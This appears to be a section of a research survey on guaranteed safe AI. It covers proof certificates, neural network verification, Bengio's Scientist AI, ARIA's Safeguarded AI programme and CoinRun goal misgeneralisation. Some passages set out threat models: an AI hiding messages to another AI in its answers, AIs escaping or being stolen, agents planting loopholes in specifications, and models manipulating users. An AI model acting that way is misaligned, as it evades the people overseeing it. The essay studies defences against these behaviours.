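An answer that meets the specification might still contain a hidden message, for example to another AI. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof showing that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This works for an arithmetic problem but not for most practical plans. If 20 jobs can be done in any order, the choice of order alone can carry about 61 bits. As a fallback, Ammann suggests capping the information an answer can carry, which gives up some rigour.

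### A certificate that fits on one line

The next example shows how much a certificate can prove, and what it takes for granted. The state of a machine is a number x, and at each step it becomes

x′ = 0.5x + u,

where u is a disturbance that the model limits to between −1 and 1. The machine is safe while x stays between −4 and 4, and it starts somewhere between −2 and 2. The whole proof of safety is

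|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + |u| ≤ 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

If x is within 2 of zero now, it will be within 2 of zero at the next step, and therefore at every later step. This one-line argument covers infinitely many starting points and every possible sequence of disturbances for as long as the machine runs, which no amount of testing could do.

Suppose the real disturbance can reach 3. The proof is still valid, because each step follows from the assumption that u is at most 1. But a machine that starts at 2 can move to 4 and then to 5, and repeated pushes of 3 would take it towards 6. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the mistake, which is in the limit on u that someone measured or guessed.

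A cautious modeller might have allowed disturbances of up to 2. The certificate would then be the whole range from −4 to 4, since 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. If the modeller allows disturbances of up to 3, no certificate exists, because enough pushes in one direction will drive the machine out of the safe range from any starting point. The more possibilities an overapproximate model includes, the less anyone can prove with it, and a model of a complicated environment may include so many that no useful action can be proved safe.

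Supporters would also monitor the machine while it runs. If x jumps from 2 to 4, the monitor can calculate that u was 3, which the model ruled out, and switch to a backup while x is still within its limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a popular software-testing tool, commented on Ammann's essay that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. The example suggests that monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model's limit on u and the monitor checks whether that limit holds. But monitoring helps only if the first unexpected disturbance is small, since a single disturbance of 10 would take x from 2 to 11 before the backup could act.

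### Certificates that computers learn

Real systems need more complicated certificates, and engineers have several kinds:

- A Lyapunov function behaves like stored energy. It is lowest at a resting state and falls along every path nearby, which proves that the system settles down. For the machine above without disturbances, x² works, because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step.
- A barrier function separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and no path can cross the line it draws.
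- A ranking function gives each state of a program a number that falls at every step but can't fall for ever, so the program must eventually stop.

For systems that involve chance, the matching tool is a supermartingale, a quantity whose average never rises from one step to the next. Suppose the water in a tank is 3 centimetres above normal, and the tank overflows at 10. Each minute the level rises by 1 centimetre with probability 1/3 or falls by 1 with probability 2/3, and the process ends if the level returns to normal. Let V = 2^(level − 10). The average of V after one minute is (1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V, so it never rises. V starts at 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, and equals 1 at overflow. If the chance of an overflow were above 1/128, the average of V would exceed its starting value, so the chance is at most 0.8%. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this form.

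Engineers used to construct most Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the physics of the system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how a neural network can learn a certificate instead. Researchers write down the conditions that the certificate must meet and train a network to meet them on samples of the system's behaviour. A solver then searches the whole model of the system for a state where the network breaks a condition. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and retrain the network. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate, however it was trained. The same process can produce a controller and its certificate together.

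The main alternative to a certificate is to replace the system with a finite map of its states and check the map exhaustively. A map that distinguishes 100 values for each of ten quantities has 10²⁰ cells. Abate thinks certificates could reduce this explosion in the number of cells because they avoid building the map. The solver still has to check the certificate, which also gets harder as systems grow.

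Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues tested this approach on chip designs in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), verifying properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Their software marks each moment when the property might be failing, such as when a request is waiting. A true failure would produce infinitely many marks. They trained a neural network to give each state a number that falls at every mark and never rises in between. Since the number can't fall forever, the marks must run out. A solver only has to check the number's behaviour over a single clock cycle, because the argument then extends to all later ones.

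On 194 standard problems, with any time limit under five hours, the method solved on average 60% more than one leading academic tool, 34% more than another, and 11% more than the best commercial tool. It was faster than the commercial tool on 75% of the tasks and at least ten times faster on 29%. This is strong evidence that learned certificates are practical. But chips are unusually convenient to verify, because the design specifies exactly how the chip works and can itself serve as the world model.

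### How large a network can anyone verify?

In the chip experiments, the neural network was part of the proof, and the system being checked was an ordinary circuit. Proving things about a neural network itself is harder. In the most common kind, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, so 512 neurons have up to 2⁵¹² combinations of states, a number with 155 digits. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough to complete a proof.

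*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check a network as the program that will actually run, including its rounding errors. The tools often succeeded on single layers, but on whole networks their success rate fell below 10%. Networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle. Some specialised tools can verify much larger networks by treating the arithmetic as exact. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks that conclusions reached this way are irrelevant because computers round their numbers, and that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully.

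A recent result goes further by verifying only a small part of a system. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained blocks that work with three language models and answer questions by following chains of statements about people. The blocks learned the task in 23 of 28 training runs. Proofs show that all 23 of these blocks answer correctly for chains of any length, within the number of processing loops allowed, if the statements contain no cycle and each question concerns two different people. The proof checker Lean has confirmed nine of the proofs.

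The checks rejected the other five blocks. One of them had answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when it could run until it settled, but with the permitted number of loops it failed on chains of four or more statements. This is a good argument for proof over testing. However, the proofs assume that each block receives the right inputs, and how well the language model reads the text still has to be measured.

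Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly agree that nobody will verify a whole frontier model this way. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, conceded this about today's transformers in a comment on Ammann's essay, and said it was the reason for using gatekeepers. With a gatekeeper, the size of the network no longer matters, and the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification instead.

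### Provably compliant systems

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed a more sweeping version in 2023. They would build the checks into the world's infrastructure, starting with chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also require proofs. Someone who stole a powerful AI, or an AI that escaped, would then be unable to use these machines for forbidden actions.

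Dalrymple and colleagues certify the output of one system for one use, while Tegmark and Omohundro want barriers that hold against any AI, including ones whose developers ignore safety. Omohundro argues that such barriers are necessary because small models that run on a phone may soon be capable enough to do harm, and governments can't supervise every phone. But his version would require manufacturers everywhere to replace their hardware, and one country's unchecked machines could weaken the protection for everybody.

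### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, would have a machine learn the world model. His proposed Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain the available data, weight each theory by how well it explains the data, and estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. A gatekeeper would block an AI agent's action if the estimate was above a threshold. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build such a system.

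The estimate could be wrong, so Bengio and his collaborators looked for a bound that would hold anyway. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the true theory a prior weight π. If the data come from that theory, its weight will sometimes fall by chance, but with probability at least 1 − δ it will never fall below δπ. This follows from the same mathematics as the water tank, because the average of 1 divided by the true theory's weight never rises.

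For example, if π is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the true theory keeps a weight of at least 0.00001 with 99% probability. The learner can then bound the probability that an action causes harm without identifying the true theory. Its bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory with at least that weight gives for the action. With 99% confidence, the real probability is no higher.

This bound is cautious in the same way as maximin. As many as 100,000 theories could have a weight of at least 0.00001, and if just one of them exaggerated the danger of every useful action, the bound could rule out all of those actions. More data would reduce the weight of false theories only if their predictions about what the learner has already seen differed from those of other theories. A theory that agrees with the others about everything except an untried action would keep its weight.

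The bound also depends on realizability, the assumption that Kosoy's programme was designed to avoid. No real network computes exact Bayesian weights over theories of the world, so Bengio would need a way to limit the approximation error. With Scientist AI, people would not have to write the world model themselves, but the guarantee would then depend on the quality of the learned model.

### Can anyone model harm to people?

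In the best known critique, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that world models good enough for the most serious threats will exist soon. His main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. He thinks that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about the body as a starting point.

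Ammann replies that this would be true only if the model had to predict the course of an illness. To prove that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. This test would wrongly forbid some gene therapies, but a sound overapproximation is allowed to reject safe cases.

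The reply greatly reduces the computation needed, but it also changes the specification. A toxin can kill someone without entering cells the way a virus does, and a plant disease can cause a famine without infecting anyone. Covering these threats would require more models, each with its own gaps. Ammann also acknowledges that her wider plan, which would combine the screening with a library of antibodies and a monitoring network, is too hard for current technology. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the science behind provably safe DNA is about a thousand years away.

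Omohundro's answer is more modest and more convincing. In his comments he says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and the machine to provably make nothing else. They never meant the machine to work out which sequences are harmless. Making only what is on the list is a property of software and hardware, which engineers know how to verify. It would stop a rogue AI from ordering an unlisted sequence, but the guarantee would cover only obedience to the list. The board would still have to judge which sequences were safe, and researchers who needed an unlisted one would have to wait.

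Social harm is harder still. Dickson asks how a proof could show that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, when even a true statement can mislead people out of context and the developer can't know where the answer will end up. Ammann doesn't try to solve this problem. She writes that natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, though it may work where the behaviour of large numbers of people averages out.

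That concession creates a problem because Ammann also presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to use systems so capable that they might manipulate the people who talk to them. A commenter on her essay asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or how much economically valuable work would be left if such systems could do only tasks with formally verifiable answers. Hatfield-Dodds similarly complains that supporters point to closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, and to general AI when they argue that it is urgent.

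A strict gatekeeper offers some protection, because an AI that can only submit a power-grid schedule has little opportunity to manipulate anyone. But people mostly use current systems by talking to them. A developer that adopted such a gatekeeper would have to give up conversation with users, and its competitors might not.

### What a valid proof can leave out

Dickson's comparison with space travel shows how narrow a real guarantee can be. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain design errors in that system, but a parachute or a transistor could still have failed, so it did not guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

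The specification can also be too narrow. Suppose an AI controls a dam, and a proof shows that the water will never rise above the top. The AI could keep the water below the top by releasing so much that it floods the town downstream. Adding the town to the specification would fix that case, but like the fix for CoinRun, it relies on somebody having thought of the problem.

Hatfield-Dodds concludes that a world model moves the problem without solving it. He would prefer researchers to ask directly what could go wrong, and why. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least requires them to be written down where different people can inspect and correct them. She also suggests using narrow AI tools to look for surprising consequences of a specification, which might have found the flooded town. Written assumptions are an advantage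 over a trained network whose assumptions nobody can read, but the advantage shrinks as the world model grows. Anyone can question the limit on u in the one-line proof, but few people could review a model of a national economy, and they might miss an assumption that matters.

Even a good model helps only if it matches the machine in use. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that the device on the bench has the same circuits, with no defects or secret additions. Someone using an AI through a website can't confirm anything about the system they are using. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need constant physical inspections. Supporters hope that tamper-resistant hardware could replace some of these inspections, and that countries which distrust each other could use the resulting evidence to enforce agreements. For instance, the operator of a computing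 centre might prove, without revealing its code, that it had stayed within a limit on training.

### Cost and competition

Verification is slow and laborious even where it works best. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, the median project to design a specialised chip spends 60% of its time on verification, and existing tools can take days to verify a small part of a circuit. Verified software also exists, including the operating-system kernel seL4, but producing it has taken a great deal of skilled labour.

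Supporters expect AI to do most of this work. Its errors in proofs matter less than usual, because a checker will reject a bad proof. *NeuroAbs* (2026) applies the same idea to modelling a system. A language model proposes simplified versions of parts of a chip design, and a solver checks that each one still allows everything the original could do. The language model can be small and cheap because the solver catches its mistakes. The solver can compare each simplification with the original design, but no such original exists for a hospital or a city, so an AI could draft a model of one much faster than anybody could check it against reality.

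The approach also has to compete with ordinary machine learning. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software wherever it performs as well as trained networks, but doubts that it will match them at what they do best. Tegmark and Omohundro would restrict powerful AI to solving formally stated problems and returning proofs with its answers. Hatfield-Dodds replies that a user could easily turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro agrees that this would be easy, and says that this is why the infrastructure itself needs protection.

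Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper and was offered co-authorship, but he also objects, on firm grounds, that the programme is "vaporware" and wants to see a demonstration. Another commenter on Ammann's essay thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects that could serve as tests had only just been funded, many by the British government's Safeguarded AI programme.

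## The Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

Safeguarded AI is the largest public test of guaranteed safe AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research unlikely to happen without it, runs the £59 million programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the paper that set out the approach. At first the programme aimed to show that a gatekeeper could make powerful AI safe to deploy. Since May 2026, it has mainly aimed to help AI agents write software and prove that the software is secure.

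### The 2024 plan

ARIA calls a programme's founding document its thesis. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's second thesis, describes the first as combining a technical aim with a political one. ARIA would show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The guarantees would resemble those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The demonstration would help build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for the first round of grants, ARIA said that few researchers had tried to provide such guarantees because most considered it impossible or impractical.

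The programme had three interdependent technical areas. The first, "scaffolding", would produce a common language for world models and safety specifications, and software to check proof certificates. The second would use machine learning to build the gatekeeper and help experts write the models. The third would test the gatekeeper in real settings, such as electricity networks and clinical trials.

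Work on scaffolding began first. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including one on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and others led by Abate and Giacobbe, who work on learned certificates. For the software and its user interfaces, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams, with a decision after a year on whether to continue. Another six teams studied social questions, such as how to combine different people's views of acceptable risk. Nine teams in the applications area had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

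### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area

The machine-learning area had two phases. In the first, up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals. In the second, one non-profit would receive £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to do the work from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the required abilities by default. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed,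 and so did the chief executive.

The cancellation was a reasonable way to avoid paying for what others were about to build, but the £18 million would also have funded an institution, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* specified as a non-profit with strong governance and security standards. The models that made the team unnecessary come mostly from companies that ARIA doesn't control, so the cancellation left the programme more dependent on the developers whose systems it was meant to make safe.

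### The end of the gatekeeper demonstration

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications area. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could offer a safer way to benefit from them. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption false. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few.

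Dalrymple gave up the director's post around this time. He still held it on 28 November 2025, when ARIA published the interview about the cancellation, but Ammann had replaced him by May 2026, when she wrote the second thesis. In an undated announcement, ARIA said that he had decided to step down after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, and gave no other reason. He remains a technical adviser.

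The programme kept the same direction when Ammann became director. She had worked on it since before it began, and ARIA says she had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. Dalrymple had proposed a formally verified firewall as the main demonstration while he was still in charge.

### The second thesis

Ammann gives two reasons for rewriting the thesis. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. AI agents can now write software much faster than anyone can check it, and Ammann wants large numbers of agents to produce proofs along with their code. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

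Ammann wants one mathematical framework that can describe a computer program, a power station and a neural network controller together, including uncertainty that a single probability cannot express. A specification could, for example, limit how much the system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This matters in a hospital, where some patients will die whatever the scheduling software does. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which modern database software is based.

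In Ammann's design, the agents would also store their work in a shared database. Each agent has its own copy, which can require a proof before it accepts a new statement. Every theorem in the database would then be true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, using tools that point out unusual cases and hidden premises. Monitors would check running systems against their world models.

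The programme is addressing cybersecurity first, while energy, supply chains and medical devices remain on its list for later. Ammann has not decided whether to open another round of applications in 2027.

### HACMS and seL4

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can resist attack comes from HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The HACMS teams built formally verified flight-control software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), expert red teams, which attack a system to test it, could not break this software.

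One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of the computer each program can use. If the microkernel works correctly, an attacker who takes over one program cannot use that program to reach the others without permission. The proof shows that seL4's code does only what its specification allows.

The red teams' attacks provided a different kind of evidence, because a determined attacker looks for whatever a specification leaves out. The attacks failed, which suggests that the HACMS specifications covered what mattered for those vehicles, at least against human experts of the time.

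Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than system size. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI could reduce the work of formal verification by finding the proofs. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, but only 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The models started from finished specifications, so the benchmark did not test whether they could work out what a program should do.

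### The 2026 funding calls

The call, which ARIA published on 20 May 2026, offered £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" would each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build and verify software that people could use. A separate red team would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack all of the software. Possible targets included the network connections of critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers themselves.

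The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the teams use the last week to study the results and choose the next target. The red team can watch the whole development process. ARIA included a red team because a specification may be incomplete and real attackers may use routes the designers never considered.

A team that started on 1 September 2026 would have time for about eight cycles before the end of November 2027. ARIA expected each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, for a possible total of £1.6 million, around half of a typical grant. A group of two to four people would make up most of the staff, so the budget is based on AI doing a large share of the work.

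ARIA hopes to give defenders a lasting advantage. An attacker who works purely through software must make the software do something its designers did not intend, and a sufficiently complete proof would rule that out. This argument doesn't cover phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. By the estimate ARIA uses, attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks, so even perfectly verified software would leave most of that cost in place.

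After the July deadline, ARIA began accepting blue-team proposals on a rolling basis and reviewing them every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next cut-off. In early December, ARIA had not set a date for the round after that and still said it would announce the successful applicants from the first.

### What the funded teams have delivered

ARIA's accounts mostly describe aims and activities rather than measured results. The theory projects were meant to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed. Some of the theorists have published mathematics that the toolkit could use. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the projects, released a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, the energy-like certificates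 that prove a system settles down. If engineers can build a large system's certificate from those of its parts, they don't have to search for one that covers the whole system at once.

The most detailed report on an application is about SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses, which they are now working with companies to test. ARIA gives no figures for money saved, medicines delivered on time or failures prevented. SAILS has therefore shown that people in the industry will help build such models, but it has not yet shown that the models are accurate enough to support a guarantee.

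The cybersecurity teams have had little time to produce results, since the first projects were not due to start until September 2026.

### Proofs from AI companies

AI companies have published more concrete results. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) described a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Compiled code is what a computer runs, so the proofs also cover any errors the compiler introduced.

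The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, where a testing tool feeds data into a library. For inputs under 64 megabytes and within a model of one type of processor and operating system, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. A program that meets this standard can still give the wrong answer. Even so, applying the same proof methods to 123 libraries is a large advance on verifying one kernel by hand.

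In November, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the software that encrypts messages for the Signal chat app. These proofs are more ambitious because they concern secrecy and authentication rather than just crashes. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, although earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. When they tried the method on versions with known flaws, the proof failed because of those flaws, as it should.

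Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines long. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, and it assumes that the basic cryptographic components are secure. A computer can therefore check about 250 lines of proof for every line that a person has to judge. This is an excellent ratio, but 26,000 lines are still a lot to review, and an error in them could make a valid proof worthless. Nobody can work out how much cheaper the method was than verifying seL4, because Google did not disclose the cost.

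Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups are pursuing the same goal. He adds that someone must still write a specification for each application first.

### Did progress overtake the programme or help it?

The results from Anthropic and DeepMind support Dalrymple's prediction that frontier models would soon supply the abilities he had planned to fund. They also show that AI-written proofs are far more practical than they were in 2024. This faster progress helps the programme's tools, but ARIA must now show what it can add to work that companies are already doing. Its best opportunities are probably in systems that combine software with physical processes, and in testing specifications with an independent red team.

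ARIA had hoped to demonstrate gatekeepers before powerful AI became widely available and use the result to persuade governments and companies to require them. It abandoned the demonstration, and with it this political aim, because models became available sooner than it expected and the evidence would have come too late to influence those governments and companies. No theorem had failed, and no experiment had shown that gatekeepers don't work.

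As a result, the programme will no longer answer its original question. A verified firewall can keep an AI-assisted attacker out of a power station, but it does not restrict what an AI inside the station does. The new plan is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of building protection into the world's infrastructure. If the cybersecurity teams succeed by the end of 2027, they will have shown that AI can make verified software affordable, but not that anyone can write a world model of a hospital or a city good enough to make a powerful AI safe there.

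The new plan also depends on being able to trust the models that help carry it out. One of Ammann's open questions is whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If agents draft both the specifications and the proofs, an untrustworthy agent could leave a loophole in a specification and then supply a valid proof. Reviewers would have to find the loophole themselves, in specifications that may run to tens of thousands of lines.

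## Whether the theorems reach trained neural networks

Theorems about idealised learners or software need a further argument before they apply to a trained network. CoinRun is a useful test case for that argument because the agent's failure is small and well understood. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, and it learned to run to the end. Each programme would need different results to prove that such an agent will seek the coin when it is elsewhere.

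### CoinRun under each theory

In the learning-theoretic agenda, the guarantee would be a regret bound. If the agent kept learning after the coin moved, it would receive no reward at the end wall, and it would have to stop heading there after a limited number of failures to keep its regret low. But the bound allows those failures, and the CoinRun agent had stopped learning by the time the researchers moved the coin, so the bound guarantees nothing about the first level with a moved coin.

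Worst-case choice could help with that first level. Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the coin or the end wall gives a reward of 10, and puts both hypotheses in a single credal set. Running straight to the wall has a worst-case reward of 0, as does fetching the coin and stopping there. Fetching the coin and then running to the wall earns 10 under both hypotheses, so a maximin agent would do that if the game let it continue. If it had time to reach only the coin or the wall, both plans would have a worst-case reward of 0 and the rule couldn't choose between them.

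The only working infra-Bayesian agent handles problems without states, so it could not play CoinRun. No theorem connects infra-Bayesian agents to networks trained by gradient descent. Even if any learner that predicts well must roughly approximate a Bayesian with some rich prior, a trained network need not keep rival hypotheses separate and prepare for the worst of them. The behaviour of the network trained on CoinRun gave no sign that it did.

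Singular learning theory would have to establish that seeking the coin has a lower free energy than running right, that ordinary training finds the solution with the lower free energy, and that the resulting network still seeks the coin in new levels. Researchers could estimate the free energies now by training an agent of each kind. Going by the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, they would probably find that running right has the lower LLC. That result would suggest that training tends to favour running right over seeking the coin.

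It could also suggest how much new data would change the outcome. Suppose that 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, as in the fix that worked, and that an agent that runs right misses half of those coins, so it loses 0.01 of the available reward on average. Suppose also that the two policies have the same LLCs as the mouse's, 126 and 329. The two free energies are equal when

0.01n = 203 log n,

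so a Bayesian learner would switch to seeking the coin after about 250,000 levels. The chain breaks at this point, because the number applies to a Bayesian learner and not to gradient descent.

For the natural abstractions programme, the promise depends on the concept "coin". Researchers would have to show that the agent has a variable matching the human concept, find it inside the network, and show that the agent aims at it. The translation theorem could help with the first task. You can tell from either half of a coin's image that a coin is there and where it is, and once you know that, seeing one half helps you little in predicting the other. The coin's presence and position are therefore close to a natural latent over the two halves. A model that meets the theorem's other conditions must contain this information.

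However, every training level put the coin next to the end wall. In those levels, the position of one reveals the position of the other, and the natural latent over the two is "the end of the level". Someone who has seen coins in many places makes different predictions about coins and walls. The theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions, so it does not apply to the coin and the wall, which the developers most need to separate. Training also rewarded the agent for its actions, not for predicting what it would see, so the agent may have no model of the kind the theorem describes.

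Guaranteed safe AI would check the agent's moves rather than its goal. CoinRun suits this approach because the game's code is an exact world model and "the agent touches the coin" is an easy specification to write. If the enemies move by fixed rules, a list of moves that ends at the coin serves as a certificate, since anyone can check it by running it through the game. A gatekeeper could let the agent play freely while a backup planner still had such a list, and switch to the planner just before the agent made a move that would put the coin out of reach.

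Someone could probably build such a system today, and it would reach the coin even if the agent inside it had not learned to pursue coins. But the developers would have to specify "coin" rather than "end of the level", and they would have seen nothing in the training levels to show that the difference mattered. Outside games, developers also have no source code to use as the world model.

| Programme | What its theorems describe | Key assumption | Checked in a real network? | Largest system measured |
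|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Idealised learners with explicit hypotheses | A useful partial model is true and among the hypotheses, and no mistake is permanent | No | A bandit agent with no neural network |
| Singular learning theory | The Bayesian posterior over a model's parameters | Gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior | Partly, in toy models | A language model with 6.9 billion parameters (LLC) and a reward model with 9 billion (susceptibilities) |
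| Natural abstractions | The latent variables of two Bayesian agents | Both agents make the same predictions about the same parts of the world | No | None for natural latents; similarity studies cover many vision and language models |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A system's output within a world model | The model includes every effect that matters for safety | No; for chips and software, the design or code can serve as the model | Networks of about 512 neurons with rounding errors included, and larger ones without; 123 software libraries |

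The founders of Resolution describe Timaeus's work as one of the few alignment agendas that connect pure theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters. The table supports this claim for measurement, but the assumption about gradient descent still has no comparable support at that scale.

### Should the theory describe today's networks?

In spring 2025, three researchers disagreed about what infra-Bayesianism is for on *abramdemski's Shortform*, Abram Demski's page for brief notes. Demski had proposed developing a safer kind of AI that companies could switch to once they took warning signs in their current systems seriously. The routes he listed included scaling up infra-Bayesianism, making small changes to current models, and inventing a new theory.

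Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the field, doubted that agents built on explicit hypotheses could soon compete with very large networks at tasks like predicting language. He expected a competitive version of infra-Bayesianism to end up as a change to how developers fine-tune a language model, to make it generalise more cautiously. Pretraining already produces a system that picks up patterns from its context, and Wyeth couldn't see what infra-Bayesianism would add to pure prediction. He also thought that regret bounds for environments without traps had little to do with building a safe agent. He warned that fewer of the theorems would carry over if developers borrowed only a general pessimism about uncertainty.

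Kosoy replied that she doesn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI, so she was not trying to meet that standard. Her best guess for such a route was still physicalist superimitation. She argued that researchers must complete the theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising. She declined to discuss rough implementations of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information could be dangerous.

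Wyeth agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency but doubted that anyone could "complete" one soon. Kosoy explained that she meant complete enough for engineers to use for its intended purpose, as information theory is. She also gave the example of computational complexity theory, which is useful even though its most important conjectures remain unproven. She added that "create" would have been a better word.

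Demski took a middle position. He thought Wyeth lacked imagination in assuming that a competitive system must be a modified version of today's training. Developers now often reward a model for whole chains of reasoning. This resembles model-free reinforcement learning, in which reward directly shapes the choice of actions. Demski suggested neural architectures closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of actions and uses those predictions to plan. He expected such a system to be more transparent, though he called the idea very speculative. In CoinRun, developers could then give the planner the coin as its target, if they could find the coin in the learned model.

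Present evidence supports Wyeth's doubts, and Kosoy's reply doesn't remove them. She answers that the theory should guide the design of a different kind of system. That aim is coherent, but the theorems will then protect people only if developers adopt that system.

The founders of Resolution work on the kind of networks that companies already train. They aim to prove theorems that assume training behaves in certain ways, and to make training in practice come close to meeting those assumptions, rather than to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. The theorem on minimising the largest regret already relies on assumptions of this kind.

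Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is another example. A theorem might show that the equilibrium of this game is safe, but the founders point out that the theorem is useless if training can't reach that equilibrium. They want learning theory to determine which equilibria training does reach. They think singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, while methods like debate would show how to intervene. Because their theories will describe simplified cases, they expect that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

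### Calculating behaviour from the weights

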